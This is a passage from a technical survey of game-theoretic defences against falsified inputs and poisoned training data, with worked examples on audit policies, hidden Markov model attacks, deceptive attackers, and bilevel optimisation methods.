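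Ignoring a sensor at random is a weaker defence than auditing it, and it can increase the error. Suppose a forecast is the average of four sensors, and the attacker can add 4 to one of them. If the defender uses all four, the forecast is off by 1 and the squared error is 1. If the defender uses two at random, the false sensor is included half the time and then moves the forecast by 2, so the expected squared error doubles to 2. The defender also loses honest readings. Random selection is more promising for a forecaster that would otherwise rely heavily on one sensor.

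### Attacks on a hidden Markov model

Caballero and colleagues work out the uncertain attacker's problem in most detail for a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves at random between states nobody can observe directly. The chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state produces observations with certain probabilities, and the user infers the states from those observations.

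For example, suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and each day it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same state. A faulty machine vibrates strongly on 80 per cent of days, and a sound one on 10 per cent. An engineer who starts from even odds and sees strong vibration three days in a row concludes that the machine now has a 98 per cent chance of being faulty.

The engineer can use the model for three kinds of inference. *Filtering* gives the probability that the machine is faulty now. *Smoothing* gives the probability that it was faulty on an earlier day, using the later readings as well. *Decoding* gives the most likely sequence of states over the whole period.

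The attacker can change the observations to influence any of these answers. In filtering and smoothing, they may want to make a particular state look more likely (state attraction) or less likely (state repulsion), or to distort the probabilities of all the states as much as possible (distribution disruption). In decoding, they may want the user to infer a particular sequence. Caballero and colleagues approximate this last aim with an objective that favours the desired sequence but doesn't guarantee that the user will infer it.

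The attacker sees all the honest observations and knows what kind of model the user has, but not its probabilities. Each attempted change may also fail, in which case the true observation stays in place. The attacker maximises the expected value of

w₁ × (benefit from the user's conclusions) − w₂ × (number of attempted changes)

The weight w₂ covers the risk of discovery. The user in this model takes no precautions.

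### Lies that may fail

In the machine example, the chance of failure affects the attack. Suppose a supplier wants to hide the fault by replacing readings of strong vibration with normal ones. The supplier does best to replace the most recent readings.

| Readings the supplier tries to replace | Apparent chance of a fault, if every change succeeds | Average apparent chance, if each change succeeds 75% of the time |
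|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Last | 61% | 71% |
| Last two | 18% | 44% |
| All three | 4% | 30% |

If each attempt to replace a reading costs the supplier the equivalent of 20 percentage points of apparent fault, the supplier does best to replace the last two readings, whether or not success is certain. At 30 points per attempt, a supplier who is sure of success still replaces two, but one with a 75 per cent chance of success replaces none. For the less certain supplier, two attempts would reduce apparent fault by an average of 54 points but cost the equivalent of 60.

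Caballero and colleagues found similar jumps in their tests. As the benefit grew relative to the cost, the best attack stayed the same over a range of values and then changed abruptly. A defender who slightly raises the risk of discovery may therefore see no effect, or may stop the attack altogether.

The first tests used a model with three states, six possible observations and five time steps. When the attacker had precise beliefs and a 95 per cent chance of success, changing a single observation could raise the user's probability for the attacker's chosen state from about zero to 0.8. In another test, one change cut the probability of a state the attacker wanted to hide from about 0.95 to 0.1. Few single changes worked this well. Changing many observations blindly had a larger effect on average, but the results varied widely.

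### Searching for a good attack

Even the five-step model allows 7,776 attacks, and the attacker has to evaluate each one against many possible versions of the user's model. With 30 possible observations and 30 time steps, there are about 2 × 10⁴⁴ attacks. Caballero and colleagues therefore compare three ways of searching.

*Monte Carlo enumeration* repeatedly draws a possible model and a pattern of successes and failures from the attacker's beliefs, tries every attack on each draw, and chooses the attack with the best average result. With enough draws it finds the best attack, but it took 30 to 55 minutes on a computing cluster for the five-step model and was impractical for larger ones. A version that needs less computation starts with a random attack, compares it with another random attack, keeps the better one, and repeats until a comparison brings no improvement.

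The *ranking-and-selection heuristic* tries only one attack on each draw. It trains a neural network on the results to predict how well untried attacks would do, then uses these predictions to choose most of the attacks it tries next. Finding the attack with the best prediction is also a difficult search, and Caballero and colleagues tested two methods for it, Monte Carlo tree search and simulated annealing.

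*Augmented probability simulation* samples attacks and possible models together, so that attacks with a higher expected gain come up more often. The preference is weak at first, so two attacks with expected gains of 1 and 0.9 come up 53 and 47 per cent of the time. The method then raises the expected gains to higher and higher powers, which strengthens this preference. At the 50th power, the better attack comes up more than 99 per cent of the time. One version starts from a low power and explores widely, while another starts from a high power and concentrates on promising attacks sooner.

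Caballero and colleagues gave each method up to 20 minutes on larger models. The high-power simulation and the ranking method with simulated annealing generally found attacks of similar expected value, and the simulation was usually faster. The other versions of these two methods often failed to find worthwhile attacks with 30 time steps. Random comparison consistently did worse than the best methods.

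The methods differed most in how many observations they changed. The table shows the results for distribution disruption in the largest model. The damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's probabilities have moved.

| Search method | Damage | Share of observations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, high starting power | 2.14 | 3% |
| Simulation, low starting power | 2.22 | 65% |
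| Ranking, simulated annealing | 2.21 | 45% |
| Ranking, tree search | 2.28 | 75% |
| Random comparison | 2.20 | 88% |

The high-power simulation did almost as much damage with one change as random comparison did with about 26. This matters to an auditor because an audit that reliably catches attackers who make many changes may miss one who makes few. If the defender had a 20 per cent chance of checking each observation, it would catch an attacker with one false value 20 per cent of the time and an attacker with 26 more than 99 per cent of the time.

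The attacks can run on an ordinary computer. In a case study on a machine with 8 GB of memory, Caballero and colleagues attacked a model that labels words by their part of speech. The attacker wanted the model to label the fifth word of a 30-word passage as a singular proper noun. Changing "six party talks" to "u.s. party talks" raised the probability of that label by 0.77. An attack meant to make a chosen label less likely had no effect.

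### Which uncertainty matters more

Caballero and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge and the chance of success separately, in models with 20 states, 20 possible observations and 20 time steps. These are the results for the high-power simulation:

| Chance that a change succeeds | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Rise in probability of the chosen state | Disruption of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
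| 95% | More precise | 0.27 | 2.06 |
| 95% | Less precise | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| 75% | More precise | 0.13 | 1.60 |
| 75% | Less precise | 0.13 | 1.08 |

For an attacker promoting one state, less precise knowledge of the model made little difference, while the lower chance of success halved the attack's effect. Part of that drop came from the attacker choosing to try to change 9 per cent of the observations instead of 15 per cent. For an attacker trying to disrupt all the states, knowledge of the model mattered more than the chance of success. As in the two-day example, the value of keeping the model secret depends on what the attacker wants and which models they consider possible.

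These tests probably understate what secrecy can do. The attacker's beliefs were always centred on the true model, so the attacker could be imprecise but never systematically wrong. Even the less precise attacker was well informed, since its belief about an observation with a true probability of 0.5 had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

The chance of success can also represent the effect of an audit. If the defender checks each value independently with a probability of 25 per cent and corrects any that are false, a false value survives 75 per cent of the time. The cost per change can then include the expected fine. Caballero and colleagues don't model an audit policy, and their assumption that each change succeeds or fails independently rules out some common audit policies.

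Suppose an attacker needs two false values to go undetected. If the defender checks each value independently with a 25 per cent chance, both go undetected 56 per cent of the time. If the defender audits exactly one value out of four, each false value still has a 75 per cent chance of going undetected, but both do so only half the time. Now suppose the attacker doesn't know the audit rate and thinks the defender is equally likely to check nothing or half of all values. Each false value again has a 75 per cent chance, but the chance that both go undetected rises to 62.5 per cent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who needs several false values to go undetected may therefore be more willing to attack a defender whose audit rate is secret than one known to check a quarter of the data.

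## How a defender allows for an unknown attacker

An attacker can study a forecaster before acting, but the defender may not know what the attacker wants, or whether an attacker exists. A worst-case defender prepares for the attacker who would do the most damage. A Bayesian Stackelberg defender assigns a probability to each possible type of attacker. A defender who uses ARA simulates the attacker's decision many times, with a different guess about the attacker's aims and beliefs each time. In the two-day example, accurate beliefs about the attacker can cut the expected loss by up to 16 per cent compared with the worst-case policy, but wrong beliefs can raise it by 19 per cent.

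### Worst-case and Bayesian policies

Suppose the attacker is a trader who profits when a forecast is too high. A Friday trader gains in proportion to the rise in Friday's forecast, and a Saturday trader in proportion to the rise in Saturday's. Either can change Wednesday's and Thursday's prices by a total of 1, and there is no fine. The defender inspects Thursday's price with probability q and Wednesday's otherwise, and the trader knows q.

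Understating Wednesday's price by 1 raises Friday's forecast by 1 and Saturday's by 1.5. Overstating Thursday's price by 1 raises Friday's forecast by 1.5 and Saturday's by 1.25. The Friday trader therefore expects to gain q from falsifying Wednesday's price and 1.5(1 − q) from falsifying Thursday's, and prefers Thursday's if q is below 0.6. The Saturday trader expects to gain 1.5q from falsifying Wednesday's price and 1.25(1 − q) from falsifying Thursday's, and prefers Thursday's only if q is below 0.45.

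The worst-case defender ignores all this and inspects Thursday 54 per cent of the time, which holds the expected loss to 1.75 against any attacker. A defender who is sure of facing a Friday trader can reduce the expected loss to 1.53 by inspecting Thursday just under 60 per cent of the time. The trader still falsifies Thursday's price, but the defender catches the lie more often.

A Bayesian Stackelberg defender who is unsure which trader it is chooses q to minimise

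p₁L(q, a₁(q)) + p₂L(q, a₂(q)) + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first type of attacker, a₁(q) is that type's best response to q, and L is the defender's expected loss.

| Defender's belief | Chance of inspecting Thursday | Loss to a Friday trader | Loss to a Saturday trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst case) | 54% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 80% chance of a Friday trader | Just under 60% | 1.53 | 1.95 |
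| 20% chance of a Friday trader | Just over 45% | 2.08 | 1.48 |

If the 80 per cent figure is right, the Bayesian defender loses 1.61 on average. The best policy jumps from 45 to 60 per cent when the probability of a Friday trader passes 46 per cent. Near that point, a small change in the defender's beliefs can therefore change the policy a lot, even though using those beliefs barely reduces the loss.

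### Simulating the attacker's decision

The policy of just under 60 per cent has another weakness. A Friday trader who overestimates q by a single percentage point will falsify Wednesday's price instead, and the defender's loss jumps from 1.53 to 1.95. An ARA defender can allow for such mistakes by treating the attacker's beliefs as uncertain too. The method is the uncertain attacker's with the roles reversed:

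1. Pick an audit policy to evaluate.
2. Draw an attacker's aims, abilities and beliefs from distributions that express the defender's own uncertainty.
3. Find the best attack for that attacker.
4. Repeat many times to estimate the probability of each attack under this policy.
5. Use these probabilities to calculate the defender's expected utility. Do the same for the other policies and choose the one with the highest expected utility (here, the lowest expected loss).

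Suppose the defender still gives an 80 per cent chance to a Friday trader, but thinks that the attacker's estimate of q could be wrong by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Three draws for a policy of inspecting Thursday 57 per cent of the time might look like this:

| Attacker drawn | Attacker's estimate of q | Expected gain from Wednesday's price | Expected gain from Thursday's price | Choice |
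|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday trader | 55% | 0.55 | 0.68 | Thursday |
| Friday trader | 61% | 0.61 | 0.59 | Wednesday |
| Saturday trader | 58% | 0.87 | 0.53 | Wednesday |

Over many draws, the results for three policies are:

| Chance of inspecting Thursday | Attackers who falsify Wednesday | Attackers who falsify Thursday | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 20% | 80% | 1.75 |
| 57% | 36% | 64% | 1.72 |
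| 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.78 |

The ARA defender chooses about 57 per cent, a safe distance from the point where Friday traders switch. The Bayesian policy of 60 per cent now does worse than the worst-case policy. But ARA saves only 2 per cent here, since most of the benefit of knowing the attacker's aims disappears when the attacker may misjudge the policy.

Simulated attacks can also help after the data arrive. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that a defender who can't tell whether data are false should average over the attacks that might have produced them. Suppose the reported prices are 2 for Wednesday and 5 for Thursday, and the defender thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone added 1 to Thursday's price. The forecasts would be 5.5 and 3.25 if the reported prices are correct, and 4 and 2 if Thursday's was altered. The defender minimises the expected squared error by forecasting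 the weighted averages, 5.05 and 2.88. This works only if the defender can calculate, for each possible attack, what the data would have been without it.

### An insider-threat example

In *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019), an organisation that collects data uses adversarial risk analysis (ARA) to protect itself against a dishonest employee. It can buy software that detects anomalies and traces where data came from, train its staff in information security, or carry out random audits. The employee sees which measure the organisation has chosen, then makes a small, medium or large attack. The attack succeeds or fails, and the organisation may identify the employee responsible. It then decides whether to upgrade its defences.

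The organisation scores outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100. For example, it gives −50 to running random audits, −100 to a successful attack by someone it never identifies, and 100 to a failed attack by someone it does identify. It also estimates the chances of each outcome. Under random audits, it thinks a small attack would succeed 50 per cent of the time and that it would identify the attacker only 10 per cent of the time.

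To predict the insider's choice, Joshi and colleagues draw the insider's scores and probabilities from distributions instead of using fixed values. For instance, the insider's estimate of the chance that a small attack succeeds under random audits averages 70 per cent but varies from draw to draw. They draw 1,000 insiders for each measure and count how many prefer each size of attack. Under random audits, 70 per cent prefer a large attack, 20 per cent a small one and 10 per cent a medium one.

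The first three columns of numbers show the organisation's expected score against each size of attack. The last two columns show averages of these scores, the first weighted by probabilities the organisation guessed directly and the second by the simulated probabilities.

| Measure | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Average, direct guess | Average, ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 | −9.9 | 8.8 |
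| Staff training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Simulating the insider changes the best choice from training to anomaly detection. A defender who plans for the worst case would also choose anomaly detection, because its lowest score, −13, is higher than the lowest score of any other option.

Random audits rank last whatever the insider does, because they are assumed to identify only one attacker in ten. If the insider's choices stayed the same, audits would have to identify about 59 per cent of attackers to match anomaly detection.

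All the inputs are invented for illustration, and some of the resulting behaviour is strange. Under anomaly detection, 84 per cent of simulated insiders choose a large attack, although they expect it to succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. They do this because the inputs make an insider much better off if the organisation doesn't upgrade its defences, and the insider expects an upgrade mainly after a successful attack, which gives it a reason to prefer that the attack fails. A defender who uses ARA should check why simulated attackers make their choices, as well as how often they make them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to test how much errors in these inputs affect the recommended defence.

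### The dispute over beliefs

Joshi and colleagues repeat the common criticism that game-theoretic solutions are too conservative. A defender who plans for the worst case may use audits on attacks that nobody wants to make. In the traders' example, this defender loses 1.75 to a Friday trader, while a better-informed defender would lose 1.53. The usual reply is that the worst-case defender is guaranteed to lose no more than 1.75, and that this guarantee requires no opinion about the attacker.

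Bayesian policies depend on such opinions. A defender who expects a Friday trader and meets a Saturday trader loses 1.95. The Bayesian can reply that a cautious defender should include a purely destructive attacker among the types. If Friday traders remain four times as likely as Saturday traders, the best Bayesian policy is the worst-case one once the probability of a destructive attacker exceeds 42 per cent. Below that, the defender still uses the 60 per cent policy, so adding the type doesn't automatically make the defender cautious.

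Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that enemies know each other's aims. They find it no more realistic to assume a common prior, as the standard theory of games with incomplete information does. Under a common prior, both sides assign the same probabilities to the possible types of player, and each knows that the other does.

The objection to a common prior is weaker for Stackelberg games, because the attacker sees the audit policy and only the defender's own probabilities matter. If the attacker sees the policy accurately, a defender who uses adversarial risk analysis with a list of simulated attackers solves the same problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg defender with the same list of types. The common prior matters when the attacker can't see the policy and has to work out what a defender with particular beliefs would do.

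Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) avoids the common prior, but the defender then faces the same endless second-guessing as an uncertain attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a noninformative distribution there.

This can lead to a predictable policy. Suppose q is secret, and the defender thinks the attacker's guess of q is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a Friday trader, the attacker then falsifies Thursday's price with probability 0.57, whatever the defender does. The defender's best policy is to inspect Thursday every time, which gives an expected loss of 1.39. But an attacker who follows the same reasoning will falsify Wednesday's price, and if that attacker is destructive, the loss can reach 3.25. The defender could add attackers who reason this way to the simulation,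 but would have to guess how common they are.

A defender can also combine the approaches by ruling out policies with an unacceptable worst case and choosing the one they expect to do best from the rest. If the expected loss must never exceed 1.80, the defender in the example can inspect Thursday 55 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance of a Friday trader, this reduces the expected loss from 1.75 to 1.72.

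### Learning from an attacker who pretends

The defender can also learn about the attacker from past rounds, but must correct for having caught lies only in the prices it inspected. Suppose attackers falsify each day's price equally often, but 90 per cent of the defender's inspections are of Thursday's price. Nine out of ten lies that the defender catches will then be about Thursday. Dividing the number of lies caught for each day by that day's chance of inspection corrects the bias, but a defender who always inspects Thursday learns nothing about the other days.

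A bigger problem is that the attacker may change their behaviour to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If an attack fails, both sides get 0.

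A defender who knows these values guards A three quarters of the time. The targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, who gains 0.75 on average by attacking A, while the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves during the learning period as if A were worth only 1, the defender concludes that the targets are equally valuable to the attacker and guards each half the time. The attacker keeps attacking A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5.

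An even split is also the defender's worst-case strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, if the attacker can imitate any type, one of the best deceptions always leads the defender to a worst-case strategy, which the defender could have calculated without learning anything. The same happens with the two traders. A Friday trader who reveals their aims gains 0.60 on average. By pretending to want only to cause damage, the trader persuades the defender to inspect Thursday 54 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent, and gains 0.69. The defender's loss rises from 1.53 to 1.75.

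The defender can respond by committing in advance to a rule for using what they learn about the attacker. In the guard example, the rule might be to guard B only 49 per cent of the time whenever an even split seems best. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence. This gains them 0.51, less than the 0.75 they would get by being honest.

Gan and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best rule of this kind when the list of attacker types is finite. For each type, they divide what the defender gets under the rule by what the defender would get if the attacker were honest, and they score the rule by the lowest of these ratios. Under the rule this method finds, no type gains by pretending to be another. When the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a simpler rule in which the defender chooses partly at random which of the attacker's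 equally good options to encourage.

In randomly generated games, deception usually did little harm, so the defender lost almost nothing by ignoring it. The defender lost much more when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because other attackers then imitated that type. The best rule avoided much of this extra loss. These results assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and they leave out gains and losses during the learning period.

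Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, include those costs. Their defender fits a model of the attacker's behaviour before each round and plans patrols around its predictions. The attacker sometimes accepts a worse result in one round in order to distort the next model. The test used 60 random games for each setting. With 12 targets and four rounds, the attacker's average payoff per round was:

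| Attacker's behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No deception | 0.03 |
| Deception, correct about the defender's learning model | 1.03 |
| Deception, wrong about the learning model | 0.20 or 0.41 |

The table is for an attacker who assumed the simplest of three learning models. In the 12-target games, an attacker who assumed the most complex model when the defender was using the simplest did worse than with no deception. The average gain per round was smaller over eight rounds than over four, partly because late deceptions have fewer later rounds to influence. But the defender lost heavily whether or not the attacker had identified the learning model. Keeping the model secret therefore reduces the attacker's reward more reliably than it protects the defender.

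### When the strength of attacks changes

Learning can fail even if the defender knows everyone's aims. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who hit different numbers of targets in different rounds. In forecasting, the equivalent would be an attacker who can falsify more values in some rounds than in others.

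In one example, the defender chooses between two plans for protecting two targets. These are the defender's payoffs:

| Plan | Attack on one target | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect target 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Protect target 2 two thirds of the time, target 1 otherwise | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Each round, the defender uses whichever plan would have done better against the past mix of attacks. The attacker can predict this choice, so they hit one target in the second, sixth and tenth rounds of every 13, and both targets in the rest. After enough double attacks, the first plan looks better and the defender uses it, but the attacker then hits only one target. That single attack makes the second plan look better, so the defender switches to it just as the double attacks resume.

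Over the first 13 rounds, the defender earns at most 4.5, but would have earned 6.75 by using either plan throughout. The same shortfall recurs in every cycle.

The defender adds random amounts to the counts of past attacks before choosing a plan, so that the attacker can't predict when the plan will change. Chen and colleagues prove that the defender's expected shortfall relative to the best fixed plan then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. No method can guarantee slower growth in general. They get the same rate with a different method when the defender sees only how many attacks hit each target, not who made them.

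This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In the example above, it limits the expected shortfall after T rounds to about 13.9√T, which is smaller than the predictable defender's shortfall only after about 6,400 rounds, or 25 years of daily trading. The random method may do better than its guarantee, but it also requires the defender to know the attackers' payoffs, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown aims.

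### What observed attacks reveal

Some defenders actively test for attacks. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that controls many small electricity sources through a network. The company secretly makes small changes to the output of some sources and checks whether the expected effects appear in voltage readings. A missing or distorted effect may mean that someone is falsifying the readings or altering commands.

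After each check, the company updates its beliefs about the type of attack and how aggressive and stealthy the attacker is. It then uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game to propose its next changes, and a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts them to current conditions. The method detected attacks effectively in simulations of two standard test networks.

The same attack can come from several kinds of attacker. Suppose an audit finds that someone added 1 to Thursday's price and left Wednesday's alone. The attacker may have no access to Wednesday's record. They may be a Friday trader with a total budget of 1, for whom Thursday's price is the better one to change. Or they may wrongly believe that the model ignores Wednesday's price.

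Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by what the attacker knows about the model, what changes the attacker can make and what the attacker wants. They prove that, for linear models, whatever a defender assumes about two of these, some version of the third would make any observed attack optimal. Seeing more attacks may not help a defender identify the attacker, because the most damaging attack on a linear model is often the same whatever the honest data are.

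The SHERLOC method looks for an attacker whose best attacks match the observed ones as closely as possible. With linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often revealed little about the real attacker. Its estimates of the attacker's capabilities scored 1.00 with two inputs but only 0.07 with 16, even with some extra information about those capabilities, on a scale where 0 is no better than the initial guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth. With curved (polynomial) models, the best attack varies with the data, so each attack gives new evidence. SHERLOC then recovered the attacker's aims and capabilities almost exactly on artificial data, but was still poor at inferring what the attacker knew.

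The inferred attacker was useful even when it was wrong. Choi and colleagues retrained models to resist either the inferred attacker or the real one, and compared the benefits. When they inferred what the attacker knew about a linear model, retraining against the inferred attacker gave 89 to 100 per cent of the benefit of retraining against the real one. In one of these tests, on handwritten digits, it gave 95 to 97 per cent even though SHERLOC had recovered almost nothing about the attacker's knowledge. However, even retraining against the real attacker often helped only a little, and in the tests of inferring the attacker's capabilities, the benefit was too small to measure reliably.

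SHERLOC needs the honest inputs as well as the false ones, so a forecaster would have to find some false inputs through audits before using it. The research covers false inputs and leaves falsified training data for later work.

A stand-in that reproduces past attacks may also be less useful for choosing audits than for retraining a model, because an attacker's response to a new audit policy depends on why they chose those attacks. If the defender in the example starts inspecting Thursday every time, an attacker who can't reach Wednesday's record has to give up, but the Friday trader switches to Wednesday's price.

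## Methods for solving the game

For a linear forecaster, the singular-value method finds the best fixed inspection, and a semidefinite program finds the best random policy. Most other versions of the game have no exact method fast enough to use. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) note in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* that even very simple bilevel problems can be NP-hard. A defender can still search for a good policy, but the result is only as reliable as the method used to predict the attack.

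### Trying every policy

The simplest method is enumeration, which requires a finite list of audit policies. For each policy, the defender finds the best attack against it and computes the resulting defender loss, then picks the policy with the lowest loss. The solution is exact if the best attacks are computed exactly.

Enumerating every attack and policy is difficult because there are so many. A poisoner who can alter 5 of 100 records has 75,287,520 sets to choose from, so testing them all at one second per attack would take about 2.4 years. Random policies can only be enumerated on a grid of probabilities. If the auditor divides the probability of one inspection among five days in steps of one percentage point, the grid contains about 4.6 million policies.

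When the list is too long, defenders often use greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the record that lowers the loss most. Choosing 5 of 100 records then requires solving 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 attack problems, which takes about eight minutes. Greedy selection can miss the best set. For the forecaster with inputs A, B and C, it chose C and A instead of A and B.

A round of swaps corrects this mistake. The defender tries replacing each chosen record with each unchosen one and keeps any change that helps, such as replacing C with B. When choosing 5 of 100 records, the defender solves at most 475 more attack problems per round. Swapping can also get stuck when only replacing two or more records at once would help.

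### Replacing the attack with equations

Another method turns the two optimisation problems into one. The defender replaces the attacker's problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an attacker's best response normally satisfies. If the attacker has no limits, these conditions require the derivative of the attacker's objective to be zero. Each limit adds the condition that either the attack has reached the limit or relaxing it slightly would gain the attacker nothing. An optimiser then finds an audit policy and an attack together.

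This works if the attacker's problem is convex, as it is for an attractive attack on a linear forecaster with squared loss. Any attack that satisfies the conditions is then a best response.

In the two-day example, suppose the attack is repulsive and the squares of the two lies can add up to at most 1. The worst attack, which causes a loss of 6.92, satisfies the conditions, but so does an attack that causes a loss of only 0.14. Making no attack also satisfies them, because very small lies do almost no damage and the derivative there is zero. An optimiser that minimises the loss will choose no attack, and the defender will wrongly conclude that nothing needs inspecting.

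A safer reformulation requires the attack to be at least as good for the attacker as the best possible one. This rules out false solutions, in which the attack is not optimal, but the defender must solve the attacker's problem to find out how well the best attack does.

### When the attacker has several best responses

If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender needs an assumption about which one the attacker will choose. An *optimistic* solution, such as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes the attack that harms the defender least, while a *pessimistic* solution assumes the one that harms the defender most.

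The choice among equally good attacks can change the audit. Suppose an attacker wants to raise Friday's forecast by exactly 1, doesn't care about Saturday's, and can change each price by up to 1. If the defender inspects nothing, the attacker can understate Wednesday's price by 1, overstate Thursday's by 0.67, or change both. Depending on the attack, Saturday's forecast rises by 0.5 to 1.5.

| Inspected day | Defender's loss, optimistic | Defender's loss, pessimistic |
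|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Wednesday | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Thursday | 3.25 | 3.25 |

An optimistic defender would refuse even a free inspection, hoping that the attacker happens to pick the mildest lie. A pessimistic defender inspects Wednesday.

Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, apply the pessimistic approach to a regression model. One of their examples is a surveyor who values houses from reported features, while sellers lie about such things as the distance to the nearest station. The surveyor chooses the model's weights w to minimise

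average of (w′D − γ)² over honest records + average of (w′X − Y)² over false records

where D and γ are the honest features and prices, X the false features and Y the true prices of the misdescribed houses. The sellers choose X to bring the predictions w′X as close as possible to their target prices. If they have several equally good lies, the surveyor assumes the worst. Each false record must also resemble the true one, with a cosine similarity of at least δ. (This measure equals 1 when two records have all their features in the same proportions.)

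Benfield and colleagues write down conditions that a solution should satisfy. They convert the either-or conditions into ordinary equations with the Fischer–Burmeister function, √(a² + b²) − (a + b), which is zero exactly when neither a nor b is negative and at least one is zero. A standard equation solver, the Levenberg–Marquardt method, then finds weights and false records that satisfy all the conditions. As with other KKT methods, the result may not be the best solution.

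Tests of the model used data on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, with a tenth of the test records falsified. The error was lowest when δ was 0.95 and the attacker controlled one training record for wine or two for houses. With many more records under the attacker's control, the error generally rose to about the level of ordinary regression, because the model was trained to resist a stronger attacker than the one in the test. A defender wouldn't know the best settings in advance.

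The pessimistic assumption probably had little effect on these results. A false record affects both sides' losses only through the price the model predicts from it. All of a seller's best lies lead to the same prediction, the achievable price closest to the target, so they all harm the surveyor equally. The optimistic version of this problem therefore has the same solution. The similarity limit is also weak, because a seller who inflates every feature by 20 per cent keeps a perfect similarity of 1 and raises the predicted price by 20 per cent.

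Benfield and colleagues also use the false records to look for vulnerable features. They suggest paying more attention to features that the attacker changed only slightly, such as a wine's chlorides. But an attacker may leave a feature alone because changing it achieves little. In the two-day example, the price to inspect is Thursday's, which the worst attack changes most.

The attacker's problem is harder in text classification. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) shows, using a threshold of −0.8, that a similarity limit can make the problem non-convex. At positive thresholds such as 0.95, the permitted records form a convex cone. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) lets the attacker choose a distribution from which to draw new messages. On two text datasets, its classifiers did better on later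 data than those from an existing pessimistic method.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a faster pessimistic method in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*. They replace the pessimistic loss with a smooth approximation, then improve the defender's decision and the estimated attack together in small steps. Each step needs only first derivatives, which suits large problems, and the method did well on spam classification. However, its guarantees require the attacker's problem to be convex and the defender's loss to be concave in the attack. Squared forecasting error is convex in the attack, so the guarantees don't cover the forecasting games here.

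### Following the gradient

Gradient methods improve the defence in small steps, allowing for the attacker's response to each change. Naveiro and Ríos Insua test theirs on a game in which the defender chooses a number d and the attacker responds with a number a:

Defender's payoff: −7d − a²

Attacker's payoff: −3(a − d)²

The attacker's best response is to set a = d, so the defender's payoff is −7d − d², which is highest at d = −3.5. A defender who treated a as fixed would keep lowering d, since each unit of reduction would add 7 to the payoff. This ignores that the attacker lowers a to match, which increases a² once a is negative and reduces the defender's payoff.

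For larger games, the method runs as follows:

1. Start with any defence.
2. Simulate the attacker's search for a best response as T small steps, each in the direction that helps the attacker most.
3. Differentiate the defender's payoff through those steps, to find out how a change in the defence would alter both the payoff and the attack.
4. Change the defence slightly in the best direction, and repeat.

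The third step has two versions. The *backward* version stores all T steps of the simulated search and works back from the end. It is fast even when the attacker can change many values, but it needs more memory. The *forward* version updates the derivatives during the search, which saves memory, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker can change.

If T is too small, the defender prepares for an attacker who stops before reaching the best response. Naveiro and Ríos Insua used 40 steps in the small game, which is more than enough. With only one step of the same size, the simulated attacker gets 60 per cent of the way to the best response, and the method settles on d = −9.72. The defender then expects a payoff of 34 but gets −26 against an attacker who plays the best response, while the correct choice would have given 12.

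In a more realistic test, a company scores wines from 11 measurements, and a rival falsifies the measurements to push the scores towards zero. Although the attacker could change about 36,000 numbers, training took 132 seconds on average, and all 20 runs from random starting points converged. When the attacker was penalised less for tampering, the error of an ordinary regression model rose, while that of the model trained on the game stayed almost constant. The test favoured the defender, who knew the attacker's target and penalty for tampering.

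The method also assumes that the attacker has a single best response and that this response changes smoothly with the defence. In audit games, the best response often changes abruptly. The Friday trader, for instance, switches to Wednesday's price when the chance of a Thursday inspection reaches 60 per cent. Just below that point, the gradient points towards inspecting Thursday more often, even though going past it makes the defender's loss jump.

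Lu and colleagues use a related method, total gradient descent ascent, to poison the training data of neural networks. Here the attacker leads, and the follower is the network that the defender trains. If x is the poisoned data, w the network's weights, ℓ the error that the attacker wants to raise and f the training loss, the attacker follows the total gradient

∂ℓ/∂x − (∂²f/∂x∂w)(∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹(∂ℓ/∂w)

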